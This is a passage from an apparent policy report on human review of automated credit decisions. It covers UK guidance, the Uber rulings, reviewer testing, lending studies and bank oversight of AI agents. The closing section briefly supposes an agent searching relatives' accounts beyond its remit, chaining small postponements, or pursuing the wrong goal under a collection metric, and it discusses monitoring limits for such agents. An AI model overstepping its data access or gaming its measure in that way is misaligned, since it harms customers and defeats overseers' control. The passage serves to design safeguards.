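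The regulator has consulted on the guidance as part of a set of drafts, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Details may change, but a firm that waits for the final text takes a risk, because the statutory test has applied since February 2026. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports some evidence that organisations apply the test unevenly.

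### The Uber and Ola rulings

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a reviewer must do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered that question on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to look for suspicious behaviour, and two members of a risk team made the final decision. Both had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case at first instance. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, explains that Uber's internal protocols also required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. On paper, this process was stricter than the one many lenders use.

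The lower court had accepted it, but the appeal court disagreed for three of the drivers and held that Uber's decisions about them were solely automated. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from an organisation that supported the drivers, quotes the court's finding that the review was not shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, or how they had influenced the result. There was no evidence that it had given the three drivers a chance to respond.

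The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had really made the decision. The reviewers could also have learned something from the interview that was not in the software's data, which they could not have done by looking at the same alert again.

The court's remark about symbolic review concerned Uber. In the Ola case, the drivers wanted information, including how the company used a "fraud probability score". Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that the court treated the calculation of such scores as automated decision-making. Ola had to give the drivers enough information to understand or challenge the decisions.

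The Uber ruling depended on what the company could prove. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which reviewers had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding. A firm with careful reviewers but poor records could lose in the same way. Northmere could at least show that underwriter 31 spent 14 minutes on a file, read a payslip and reversed the refusal. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the article the court applied also covers automatic refusals of credit.

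In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for decisions that software made between 2018 and 2022 without human intervention. The software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator. Uber has appealed. A spokesperson said the company's policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

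That case included temporary suspensions, so it matters to banks that freeze accounts automatically and promise to investigate later. The ICO draft also cites an account freeze over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. A bank may have good reason to freeze first, since the money could be gone within minutes, but it should treat the freeze as a decision in its own right and give the customer a quick way to reach someone who can lift it.

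### Designing the review

An underwriter who sees the model's score first can work quickly and benefit from a model that has combined hundreds of inputs, but she may also start looking for reasons to agree with the score. Recording her own view before she sees it prevents this, but takes longer and means she forms that view with less information.

Northmere could hide the score on 80 randomly chosen referrals a day until the underwriter has recorded a view. If this adds 2 minutes to each referral, it adds 160 minutes a day, which 12 people can just about absorb on a normal day. Last quarter underwriters agreed with the software on 98% of referrals. If their first views agree with it on only 85% of the referrals with hidden scores, seeing the score probably changes about 13 decisions in every 100. Only a test against outcomes can show whether those changes are for the better.

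For the other referrals, an easier precaution is to have the underwriter compare the payslip with the stored income before the score appears. A list of the inputs that most affected this applicant's score would also help, because an income of £7,200 would be near the top.

Many firms ask for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the software. The ICO's audit toolkit recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them, which is useful for finding faults. But if an underwriter has 6 minutes for each referral and the override form takes 3, she can save half her time by agreeing with the software. The log also leaves out the 98% of referrals where the reviewer agreed, so it isn't evidence that anyone reviewed them.

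Northmere could ask for a code and one fact from the file in every case, such as "payslip matches income". At 30 seconds each, 800 of these entries would take less than 7 hours, so Northmere would need one more underwriter. That seems worth paying for, because agreeing with the system would no longer be the easier choice, and an auditor could check the facts against the files. Requiring a long explanation for every decision would mostly produce copied text.

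A second reviewer adds little unless the two work separately. If each misses 40% of the software's errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 16%. If the second reviewer can see the first's decisions and catches only a tenth of what the first missed, together they miss 36%, and the review takes twice the staff time. Uber's use of two reviewers did not persuade the appeal court, and adding a third would not have helped without evidence of what the reviewers did.

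The effect of requiring two reviewers also depends on what they must agree on. If both must agree to a refusal, either one can protect the applicant. If both must agree to an override, either one can block it, so the software's recommendation will stand more often. Northmere should require two reviewers only for rare and serious decisions, and let either one stop the harmful outcome. At 20 account closures a day, with two reviewers each spending 30 minutes per case, the reviews would take 20 staff hours a day, or about three people.

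### Appeals

Customers start appeals, usually after a decision has taken effect. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) therefore separates appeals from any review before a decision. Under the draft, a firm must tell people how to challenge an automated decision when it gives them the decision, and must explain which parts of their case influenced it. The firm has one month to act on a challenge, and can take two more if the request is complex. The reviewer should see all the data the system used and any new evidence from the customer.

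Spot checks don't satisfy this duty, because the customer has no part in starting them. An automatic refusal is still an automated decision even if the customer has a right to appeal it. A lender may need both forms of review for different customers.

Appeals find some of the errors that staff would never look for, but miss most of them. An applicant has to realise that something is wrong, find out how to complain and then make the effort to do so. Suppose 40% of the people who reach each step complete it. Of the 150 people a day whom the wage fault wrongly excludes, about 10 will appeal. If a clearer letter and a shorter form raise each proportion to 60%, about 32 will. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, an opinion piece, calls for appeals that are free, easy to find and quick to use. The arithmetic supports this because improvements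 at each step multiply.

The people who give up may also differ from those who persist. Someone who has been refused credit before may believe the letter and not appeal. Northmere can compare the addresses and pay patterns of people who appeal with those of everyone it refuses, and try a different letter for groups in which few respond.

Cost is a weak excuse for hiding the right to appeal. Northmere received 1,200 requests last quarter. At 15 minutes each, they took 300 hours. Spread over 90 days, that is less than half of one person's working day. Ten times as many requests would need about five people.

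Customers rarely appeal against an approval. The Commonwealth Bank customers who received overdrafts they could not afford had little reason to object at the time, so the bank needed to find that error itself. Appeals are also too slow for some decisions. A customer whose payment is blocked at a shop till can't wait a month for an answer, so the useful safeguard is a phone line to someone who can release the money.

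When reviewers often reverse decisions, the ICO warns, the system itself may have a problem, as it did when Northmere's reversals jumped last quarter.

### Who takes the blame

Critics object that human review can put responsibility on someone who has no real control. The underwriter did not choose the model, the cut-off or the supplier of bank data. If her manager gives her 3 minutes and she approves a wrongful refusal, the audit trail will show her code beside it. Better records make this worse, because they identify her more reliably than they identify the person who cut her time. The lender can then dismiss or retrain her and leave the process unchanged.

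Biber goes further, arguing that reviewers cannot examine all the data analysis behind such a system and may detect only obvious failures. Human oversight therefore cannot by itself justify the system's use or its decisions. A firm should first show that the use is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Biber was writing about an earlier draft of the EU's AI Act and took many examples from public authorities, but a lender's underwriters face the same difficulty with a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

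Defenders can reply that obvious failures, such as the wage error and the missing rent at Commonwealth Bank, are worth catching. Without a reviewer, an applicant would have nobody to show her payslip to. Biber also regards human oversight as crucial, but not sufficient on its own.

The objection is right about reviewers who have neither the time nor the power to change a decision. They give a lender little protection, since the ICO's draft and the Uber ruling both point towards treating such decisions as automated. The lender should describe these decisions as automated, offer a proper appeal and stop asking staff to sign them off. Where a reviewer does have some control, she should be responsible only for what she could have seen and changed in the time available. The manager who set the caseload should answer for the rest.

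The Financial Stability Board suggests documenting who is responsible for oversight at each stage of a system's life. Northmere can also include this in the decision record by storing the number of files in the underwriter's queue that day, the minutes allowed for each, and the name of the manager who set them. An investigator who finds a bad decision will then see the workload and time limits the manager set alongside the underwriter's decision.

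## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

An underwriter can meet all the UK regulator's criteria for meaningful review and still miss the software's errors. Northmere's board can see that its underwriters currently override the software in 2% of referrals, but nobody can tell from that figure whether they override the right ones.

Suppose two teams each review 10,000 referrals. In each batch, the software makes 200 wrong recommendations, for example because it used the wrong income figure. Each team overrides 200 recommendations.

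| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 150 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 50 | 190 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 100 | 380 |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 5% |
| Share of correct recommendations spoiled | 0.5% | 1.9% |

Team A halves the number of wrong decisions, while team B nearly doubles it. Team B's reviewers do barely better than chance, since overriding 200 files at random would have corrected about four errors and left 392 wrong decisions. Yet both teams have the same override rate as a team that corrected all 200 errors and overrode no correct decisions.

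The last two rows of the table separate the teams, and a lender needs both. Let *e* be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *s* the share of correct recommendations that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

When 2% of recommendations are wrong, overrides fix more errors than they introduce only if reviewers are more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Team A is 147 times as likely to do so, while team B is less than three times as likely.

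Reviewers find it harder to reduce the number of errors as the software improves. If Northmere improves its model so that only 50 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers must be more than 199 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. With the same catching and spoiling rates as before, team A would correct about 38 errors and introduce about 51, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to about 63. Northmere should therefore retest its reviewers whenever the model improves substantially.

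Counting errors also treats them all as equally costly. Suppose all 150 of team A's corrections approve customers who repay, and all 50 of its mistakes approve customers who default. Northmere gains £15,000 from the first group and loses £95,000 on the second, so it should calculate both shares separately for approvals and refusals. Applicants' losses matter too, since a wrongful refusal may cost Northmere £100 and the applicant much more.

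### Planting errors with known answers

To measure the share of errors caught, Northmere has to know which recommendations are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant some. A tester copies an old application that plainly deserved approval, replaces the name and address with invented ones, and introduces one fault, such as labelling weekly pay "monthly" or adding a stranger's debts. She runs the software, which now recommends refusal, and puts the file in the underwriters' queue. She intercepts the underwriter's decision before it reaches the letter system or the credit bureau.

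Ten planted files a day would take the underwriters about an hour and give Northmere 100 results in ten working days. Suppose they catch 60 of the 100 errors. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 50% to 69%, so Northmere can be fairly sure that the underwriters miss at least three errors in ten, but it can't measure small changes reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 planted files before the change and another 350 after it.

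The results are even less precise for individuals. Each of Northmere's 12 underwriters would see about eight of the 100 files. For one who caught five of eight, the interval runs from about 31% to 86%, so bonuses based on these results would mostly reflect luck.

Planting files is a poor way to measure how often reviewers spoil correct recommendations, because they rarely do. If Northmere planted 100 files with correct recommendations, team B would spoil about two of them, with a 15% chance of spoiling none. It's easier to re-examine real overrides, since each one either corrects an error or spoils a correct recommendation. A senior underwriter with access to all the evidence could recheck 200 overrides in about 50 hours, at 15 minutes each. The pile should also include some files in which her colleague agreed with the software, so that she doesn't know which way the colleague decided.

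Reviewers may recognise the planted files. An employer's phone number that nobody answers or a bank statement from last year would reveal that a file is a test. If every planted file contains the same wage error, underwriters will quickly tell each other about it. Northmere can vary the faults and have a colleague answer the phone. It can also compare the time underwriters spend on planted and ordinary files, or show them a mixed pile afterwards and ask them to pick out the planted ones. If they do much better than chance, the test probably overstates how many errors they normally catch.

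Planting too many errors has a similar effect, because people look harder when they expect to find something. At Northmere, ten planted errors a day would raise the share of wrong recommendations in the queue from 2% to about 3.2%, which few underwriters would notice, but all of them would notice 100 a day. Staff should know that Northmere runs such tests, though not when, and that it uses the results to judge the process, not to punish them. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful, which is a benefit as long as the tests continue.

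Planted errors work for testing whether reviewers catch factual mistakes, such as a wrong income, but not for testing their judgement, because nobody knows whether an applicant with a true 5% chance of default should get a card. To test these decisions, Northmere can give the same file to two underwriters who don't confer. If they disagree on 30% of files, at least 15% of their decisions must be wrong, because one of the two is wrong in each disagreement. Agreement proves much less, since both may have made the same mistake.

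Outcomes are better evidence where Northmere can get them. It could let software decide a random half of its referrals, as suggested earlier, and compare the two halves' profit per referral a year later. Comparing default rates alone would be misleading, because a team that approves hardly anyone will have very few defaults.

### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on whether professionals correct a biased system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany, each of whom made 12 choices between two applicants.

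The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, each received a loan of 100 points, which the researchers tripled, and decided how much to send back. The recruiters chose whom to "hire" for the sums, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Recruiters and bankers could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if they chose well.

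About a third of the professionals chose without help from a model. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model, which used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of model they had, and warned the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

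| Bankers' average repayment, in points | Generic model | Fair model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the applicants they chose | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| If they had always followed the model | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |

Neither model helped the bankers choose better borrowers, and bankers without a model did no better than chance. The recruiters' results were similar. With the generic model, they picked people who completed 59.9 sums on average. If they had followed its advice, the average would have been 64.8.

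*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

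The generic model's bias still affected the professionals. Without a model, as a group they somewhat favoured women. With the generic model, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality gap remained. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

The professionals in this experiment rejected the software's advice almost half the time, but they ignored most of the useful advice and still let the bias through. A bank could therefore mistake a high rejection rate for a sign that its staff are filtering out bias. The researchers removed more gender bias by changing the model's inputs than the professionals did by reviewing its output, although the change cut the lending model's measured accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

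The experiment probably somewhat overstates the models' performance, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test them on. The stakes were also low, with bankers earning an average of €4.40. More importantly, the professionals could not phone an applicant or ask for a payslip, so they had only the facts that the model had already used.

People deferred far more in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three candidates to interview from a group of five, four of whom were equally qualified. Names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They followed the biased recommendations 90% of the time, according to the headline of TechRepublic's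 *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap between 55% and 90%. The Washington participants lost nothing by accepting the advice, because the qualified candidates were equally good. The European professionals had money at stake and had just stated their own preferences among applicants. A lender therefore has to measure how its underwriters behave with its own software and files, rather than apply a standard rate of automation bias to them.

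### Earlier doubts about human oversight

These results fit a longer history of scepticism about human oversight. In 2022 Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works.

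Two years later Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as an underwriter does, while people and AI together did better at creating content. Together they tended to beat either one alone when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when it was better.

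The comparison with "the better of the two" is demanding. The meta-analysis gives reason to doubt that adding a person to a good model will improve its decisions, but not to take the software away from underwriters, since people with AI usually did better than people without it. But few of the experiments gave people information that the AI lacked, and evidence from real lenders suggests that such information matters a great deal.

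### When loan officers know more than the software

In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomised experiment in US car lending. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people, and had 6.8% lower default rates. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, where the algorithm's performance hardly changed.

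Most lenders, including Northmere, let software decide the easy cases and send the hard ones to people, which is the opposite of what this result suggests. A case may be hard because many facts interact, and a good model handles those cases better than a tired underwriter. It may also be hard because facts that matter are missing from the data, and then somebody has to find them.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the value of such missing facts with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. The firms subscribed to a platform that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the firms a slider that let staff raise or lower the recommended limit to "incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw no change.

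Firms with the slider deviated more from the recommendations. Over the next two months, the share of customer credit that became overdue fell 13% more at these firms than at the others. All of the improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, for which the platform had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

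Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made late payment worse at firms with the slider. Staff may have deliberately accepted more risk to win sales, because total orders at these firms rose 68% more than at the other firms. A lender therefore needs to know what its staff were trying to achieve before it can judge whether they made a mistake.

The trial was short, and most of the "defaults" were payments up to 30 days late. The three researchers chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan in advance, and one of them sat on the platform's advisory board. The trial also did not compare people with a machine acting alone. Before the trial, the credit that firms gave already differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, so the slider added to the discretion people already had.

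A more recent paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 its software decided every application. When regulators capped interest rates, the software began rejecting too many applicants, so in mid-2023 the company hired loan officers to make the final decision. Each officer reads the software's report, spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague who handled the application, and then decides.

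The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with their estimate of what the software's terms would have earned. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, or 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000, although they raised it in 52% of cases. The software had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved, so the officers overrode it very often with little average effect on profit.

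The value officers added varied around this average, in a pattern much like the one in the slider trial. Officers added more when their notes recorded facts that the software could not easily use, such as a family's promise of support or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due.

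The comparison leaves out refused applications, so it doesn't count cases where an officer stopped a bad loan that the software had recommended. The company had also hired the officers to approve more loans, so profit per loan measures only part of what it wanted from them.

In 2018 people had an advantage with companies that had little public information about them. By 2024 the Chinese lender's software used over 20,000 variables, language models and image recognition, but the lender's officers still contributed when they learned something in conversation. People's advantage is probably narrowing to facts that nobody has recorded, but the two studies differ in country, product and method, so they can't establish a trend.

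### Discretion and race

Human discretion can also introduce prejudice. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared US lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated systems run by government-related mortgage programmes. These systems are not allowed to use race or substitutes for it, such as neighbourhood. Lenders can be stricter or more lenient than the systems recommend.

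The data covered nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants, a rate about nine percentage points higher than for White applicants. Among applicants with the same automated recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to two points among applicants who also had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans. The corresponding gap was about one point for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

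The remaining gap appeared in both kinds of override. Lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants the software had recommended, and more likely to approve White applicants it had not. This pattern could reflect discrimination, but the researchers attributed at least part of it to risk factors missing from their data, such as savings. The automated systems were not given applicants' race, yet they rejected Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than White applicants who looked identical in the data, so they must have used such factors.

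When the researchers compared individual lenders, those that were strictest with White applicants had the largest unexplained gaps, while the least strict had gaps near zero. The strict lenders' loans also performed better than expected, which is consistent with these lenders reacting to real risks. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the two-point gap overstates the role of unequal treatment. A well-known study from the early 1990s had found a gap of about eight points, so human discretion seems to do less damage in this closely regulated market than it once did.

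A lender can answer more of this question than outside researchers can, because it has the savings statements and the underwriters' notes. Northmere could take every override in a quarter, separate those that helped the applicant from those that hurt her, and compare how often each kind occurred across groups with similar files.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders decided whom to serve, but the US government fully guaranteed the loans, so risk could not explain racial differences in lending. When a group of smaller banks automated their loan processing, the share of these loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by six percentage points, from 4.4%. Part of the increase came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas, but 4.3 points remained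 after the researchers controlled for such differences.

They also had about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had distributed among lenders almost at random. Highly automated lenders were equally likely to lend to Black-owned firms and others, while at conventional lenders Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan. Automation made more difference in places with more racial hostility, as measured by racist internet searches and other indicators. This suggests that automation removed some prejudice from the process.

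The banks had automated tasks such as checking payrolls, not judgements about credit risk, so the result is weak evidence about credit models, which can have their own biases. It applies more directly to queues, because lenders were facing up to 1,000 times their normal number of applications and staff had to choose whose file to open first. If Northmere's underwriters can pick files from the queue, some applicants may wait longer because of their names. Assigning files in order of arrival would prevent that at almost no cost.

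### Training, explanations, incentives and workload

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. The same encouragement could easily harm a team like the European bankers, who already disregarded good recommendations. Northmere should find out whether its reviewers trust the AI too much or too little before it designs the training.

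Training aimed at prejudice had a modest effect in the Washington hiring experiment. HRD reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias. If that is a relative change, a gap of 20 percentage points would shrink to about 17. Participants chose candidates soon after the test, so the effect may not last through a year of underwriting.

The evidence that explanations help reviewers is weaker than their popularity suggests. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone who had a model also saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, yet they chose no better than people without a model. Nobody saw the grades without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped a little or made no difference.

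Reviewers also rarely learn whether they were right. Participants interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained about this and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the work, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment didn't test this, but Northmere could do so cheaply by showing half its underwriters the planted errors they missed and checking whether they catch more the next month than the other half.

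Incentives have a clearer but mixed effect. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly counting the default rate of approved loans when it assessed its officers. After that, officers made better use of what they learned from applicants, and personal connections did less harm. But complex files and tiredness hurt their decisions more than before, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about. Pressure from being behind colleagues did no less harm than before. All the officers moved to the new system on the same day, so other events that summer may explain some of the difference.

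The same data are a rough guide to the effects of workload. Chen and colleagues found that officers contributed slightly less during the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner. Complexity, which they measured partly by whether an officer lacked experience of the borrower's industry, was considerably more strongly associated with poor results. A manager might therefore gain more by assigning files to officers who know the borrower's industry than by shortening shifts.

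Northmere can use planted errors to estimate the cost of catching more errors by giving underwriters extra time. Suppose it raises the time allowed per referral from 6 minutes to 12 on randomly chosen days, and the share of errors caught rises from 60% to 70%. With 800 referrals a day, of which 16 contain an error, the underwriters would catch 1.6 more errors a day. The extra 80 hours would cost £2,400 at £30 an hour, or £1,500 for each additional error caught.

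Northmere could catch each error at a much lower cost by giving the extra time only to suspicious files. If 80 of the 800 referrals show a mismatch between the applicant's stated income and bank data, and those 80 contain 12 of the 16 errors, the same improvement would catch 1.2 more errors a day for £240, or £200 each. That is still more than the £100 Northmere earns from a customer who repays, so a lender that counted only its own profit would not pay to catch these errors.

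## Overseeing generative models and AI agents

Banks now use generative chatbots and AI agents, and controls built for credit models need changes before they work on either. A lender can test its underwriters with planted errors because each referral ends in one decision that someone can mark as right or wrong. A chatbot that explains late fees in its own words makes no such decision, and an AI agent makes many decisions over the 25 steps it takes to rearrange a customer's debts.

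### Why the usual controls fail

Validators can test a credit model by comparing its predicted probabilities with actual defaults, but they have no equivalent test for generated text. One bank in the Financial Stability Board draft uses generative AI to write preliminary credit proposals for small businesses, cutting the time per proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The bank reported over 80% accuracy in extracting financial data, and its credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable. If the accuracy figure means that about four in five numbers were right, a proposal with ten numbers would contain about two wrong ones. The approvers' ratings measure whether they found the text useful, not whether it was true. Validators therefore need several measures, such as the share of numbers that match the source documents and the share of drafts that leave out a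 serious risk.

Generative models can also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose Northmere's chatbot misstates the late fee in 5% of its replies. A validator who asks about the fee once has a 95% chance of getting a correct answer. She would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. She would then have to try other wordings, because a small change in a question can greatly change the answer.

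The model may change after she has finished. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting at which experts from finance, technology and universities discussed how little control firms have over vendors' updates, which are often made at short notice. Northmere can detect changes to its vendor's fraud score by sending the same invented payments every morning, because the same payment normally gets the same score. The chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, so Northmere has to compare failure rates instead. If 200 stored questions usually produce about four bad answers, that number will typically vary by two in either direction by chance. Fourteen bad answers one morning would be a good reason to suspend the chatbot and ring the vendor.

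Small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 25 steps without a mistake in only 78% of cases. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 98%. Some mistakes are harmless and the agent may correct others, but people can't approve every step to catch the rest. An agent that takes 25 steps for each of 2,000 customers a day takes 50,000 steps a day. At one minute per step, approving them would take about 119 people working seven hours a day.

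### Supervisors' doubts about the human in the loop

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Several participants thought that traditional validation, which focuses on how a model turns inputs into outputs, would be unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limiting the outcomes of whole systems. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They are right that nobody can trace by hand how a large language model arrives at a sentence, but regulated firms also have an interest in lighter validation.

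Some members of the Consortium said in February that keeping a human in the loop might become harder as firms adopt agents and use them outside the back office. One thought that firms might have to monitor a system's components in real time, rather than its outputs. The roundtables had put more weight on outcomes, but outcomes alone can mislead. For example, an agent might search through the accounts of a customer's relatives before offering him a fair repayment plan. Only a check on the agent's steps would reveal the breach of privacy.

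In her June speech, Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones might be needed. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift for the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. A month earlier, Alexander (2026) had reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

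Human approval still makes sense for consequential actions. Breeden was talking about approval of every action, which is impractical mainly because there are so many. Few of an agent's actions seriously affect a customer, so a lender can check the ones that do. Approval matters most for actions that are hard to undo, such as selling a debt to a collection firm. UK and EU law also often entitles customers to human intervention after a significant automated decision, so the lender needs staff who understand these cases anyway.

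Deciding which actions are consequential is harder. An agent allowed to postpone a payment by up to 14 days could do so six times in a row, leaving a customer 12 weeks behind and owing interest, although no single postponement looked serious. Limits have to cover the total effect on a customer as well as each action. Experiments show that reviewers can miss most of what they are supposed to catch, so a lender should keep an approval step only if the lender also tests the approvers.

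### US supervision after SR 26-2

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, and the OCC said in its April bulletin that it would issue a request for information about them. Even so, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

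Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. However, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of attorneys general wanted Congress to act.

On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap by announcing a framework that its examiners may use to evaluate AI at banks (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots too. The OCC explains that the framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, because SR 26-2 deals with other models.

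Under the framework, a bank could apply stricter controls as the potential consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, an agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Focusing on consequences is a better starting point than the definition in SR 26-2, which excludes fixed rules whatever decisions they are used to make.

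*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. Under the framework, a bank "may" document an AI agent's purpose, which data and systems it can use, and when a person should review or suspend it. An examiner can ask for that document, but a bank without one has broken no rule unless its practice is unsafe or breaches another law.

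Banks may also consider human oversight when they rate a use's risk. An agent could then get a low rating because a person approves its actions, even if that person approves everything without checking. As with other models, it is safer to rate the inherent risk before counting safeguards.

### An agent for customers who cannot pay

Suppose Northmere sets up an agent to answer cardholders who are struggling with their payments. The agent can read the cardholder's account, ask about income and spending, and make some changes by itself.

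| Action | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the account | Agent | That customer's account only |
| Pause reminder letters | Agent | 30 days, once in six months |
| Postpone a payment | Agent | 14 days, once in six months |
| Cancel a late fee | Agent | £12 per customer a month; £3,000 a day in total |
| Set up a reduced payment plan | An adviser, on the agent's proposal | 12 months |
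| Refund money | One adviser up to £500, two above that | Only to the bank account on file |
| Refuse help, report a default to a credit bureau or sell the debt | An adviser | The agent may only prepare the file |
| Change bank details or open another customer's account | Staff, outside this system | The agent has no access |

The Financial Stability Board suggests similar controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, including human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a certain value. A limit on each transaction is not enough by itself. If a fault made Northmere's agent cancel a £12 fee for each of its 2,000 daily customers, the lender would lose £24,000 a day without breaching that limit. The limit on the daily total would stop the loss at £3,000.

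Suppose 300 of the 2,000 customers need a payment plan, which takes an adviser 6 minutes to check, and another 40 need a refund or a serious decision that takes 30 minutes of staff time. This work would take 50 hours a day and need about seven people instead of 119.

Suppose a man who has lost his job writes that he can pay £40 a month, although his minimum payment is £120. The agent pauses his reminders, then misclassifies his redundancy payment as a monthly salary and proposes a plan of £90 a month. If the adviser sees only the agent's summary, "customer can afford £90", she will probably approve the plan. Her screen should therefore also show the man's message and the bank entry that the agent classified as salary.

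The Financial Stability Board also suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. Approving 299 of 300 plans could mean that the agent is very good or that advisers aren't reading the plans. Northmere can find out which by planting a few plans like the £90 one. If advisers keep lowering the proposed payments, the agent is probably pursuing the wrong goal, for example because Northmere measures it by the money it collects in the first month.

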